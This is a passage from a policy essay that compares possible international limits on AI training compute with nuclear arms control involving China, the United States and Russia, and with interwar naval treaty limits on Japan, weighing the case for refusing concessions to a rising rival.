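China's position in compute is thus very close to its position in nuclear warheads, where it has refused limits. It has long argued that its arsenal is too far behind those of the United States and Russia to belong in arms talks, according to The Irish Times' *Of nuclear arms and men* (2026). China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States had 3,748 at the last official count and Russia has about 4,600. Feng (2026), in *Donald Trump’s Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China’s Hands*, cites an American estimate that China will probably have more than 1,000 by the end of the decade.

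China's latest statements are slightly more open. On 19 November 2026 Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Xi called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons but did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins any limits. That morning Trump had said that China answered American requests to stop building with "will you reduce your nuclear weapons by 2,000 weapons?" If Trump reported this accurately, China was asking for something like Japan's low common limit, though the cut would still have left the United States with about 1,750 warheads and China with about a third as many.

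No negotiations on numbers have followed. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) proposes that the nuclear powers freeze their forces at their present size, which would hold China to a fixed ratio of 16 percent of American warheads. Lewis makes a more promising suggestion, that the United States, Russia and China each promise to keep no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. The United States had 659 at the last exchange of data, in 2022, and Russia had 540. Lewis puts China at about 492, or 642 if it loaded every silo. None of the three would have to make cuts, and the missiles and bombers could be counted by satellite.

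Lewis admits that the ceiling would not stop China from moving towards parity in warheads, and presents it as a way to gain time. A limit on each training run has a similar appeal for compute, since it applies equally to both countries and does not change their unequal stocks of compute. But it would ban some kinds of runs that companies in both countries have already done, so it would restrain them much more than Lewis's ceiling would restrain the nuclear powers.

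### The case for refusing

The strongest reason to distrust any lesson about conceding more to Japan is that it invaded the rest of China in 1937 and attacked the United States and Britain in 1941. Under a common limit at Japan's level, the United States would have entered that war with nine battleships instead of seventeen, and Japan would have matched it without building anything. On this view, Britain and the United States were right to refuse, and a rising rival should be given no room to grow.

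Dodge and Hochberg make the equivalent argument about AI. They argue that China is behind in models and chips, so slowing everyone down helps China, and that the United States should go as fast as it can while denying China the means to follow. R Street also fears that other countries would use American limits to catch up.

The objection is convincing for a low ceiling but much weaker for a high one, because refusing Japan the right to build did not stop it from building. Japan's 1937 and 1939 plans called for more tonnage than it could have added under a ceiling at the British level. Japan fell behind because American shipyards outbuilt it, and under a high ceiling the Americans could have kept every ship they had. The Two-Ocean Navy Act would have broken the treaty's limits, but the treaty would hardly have survived the war in Europe that led Congress to pass the act.

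Britain and the United States could also have conceded more to Japan without granting equality. Meeting Japan's whole demand in 1930 would have made little difference in a war, and it might have kept in office the admirals who thought a war with the United States unwinnable, though nobody can know.

How far this reply applies to compute depends on whether a mistake could be corrected. The United States had years of warning in the 1930s and could outbuild Japan once it chose to. Daley considers the possibility that a large enough lead in AI would give a country a lasting and decisive advantage. In that case the leader would have little reason to accept even monitoring, and letting China build under a high ceiling for a few years could leave the United States permanently behind. If leads in AI turn out to be temporary, as the American lead has been so far, a high ceiling would be less risky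 for the United States, which could resume building if China broke the agreement.
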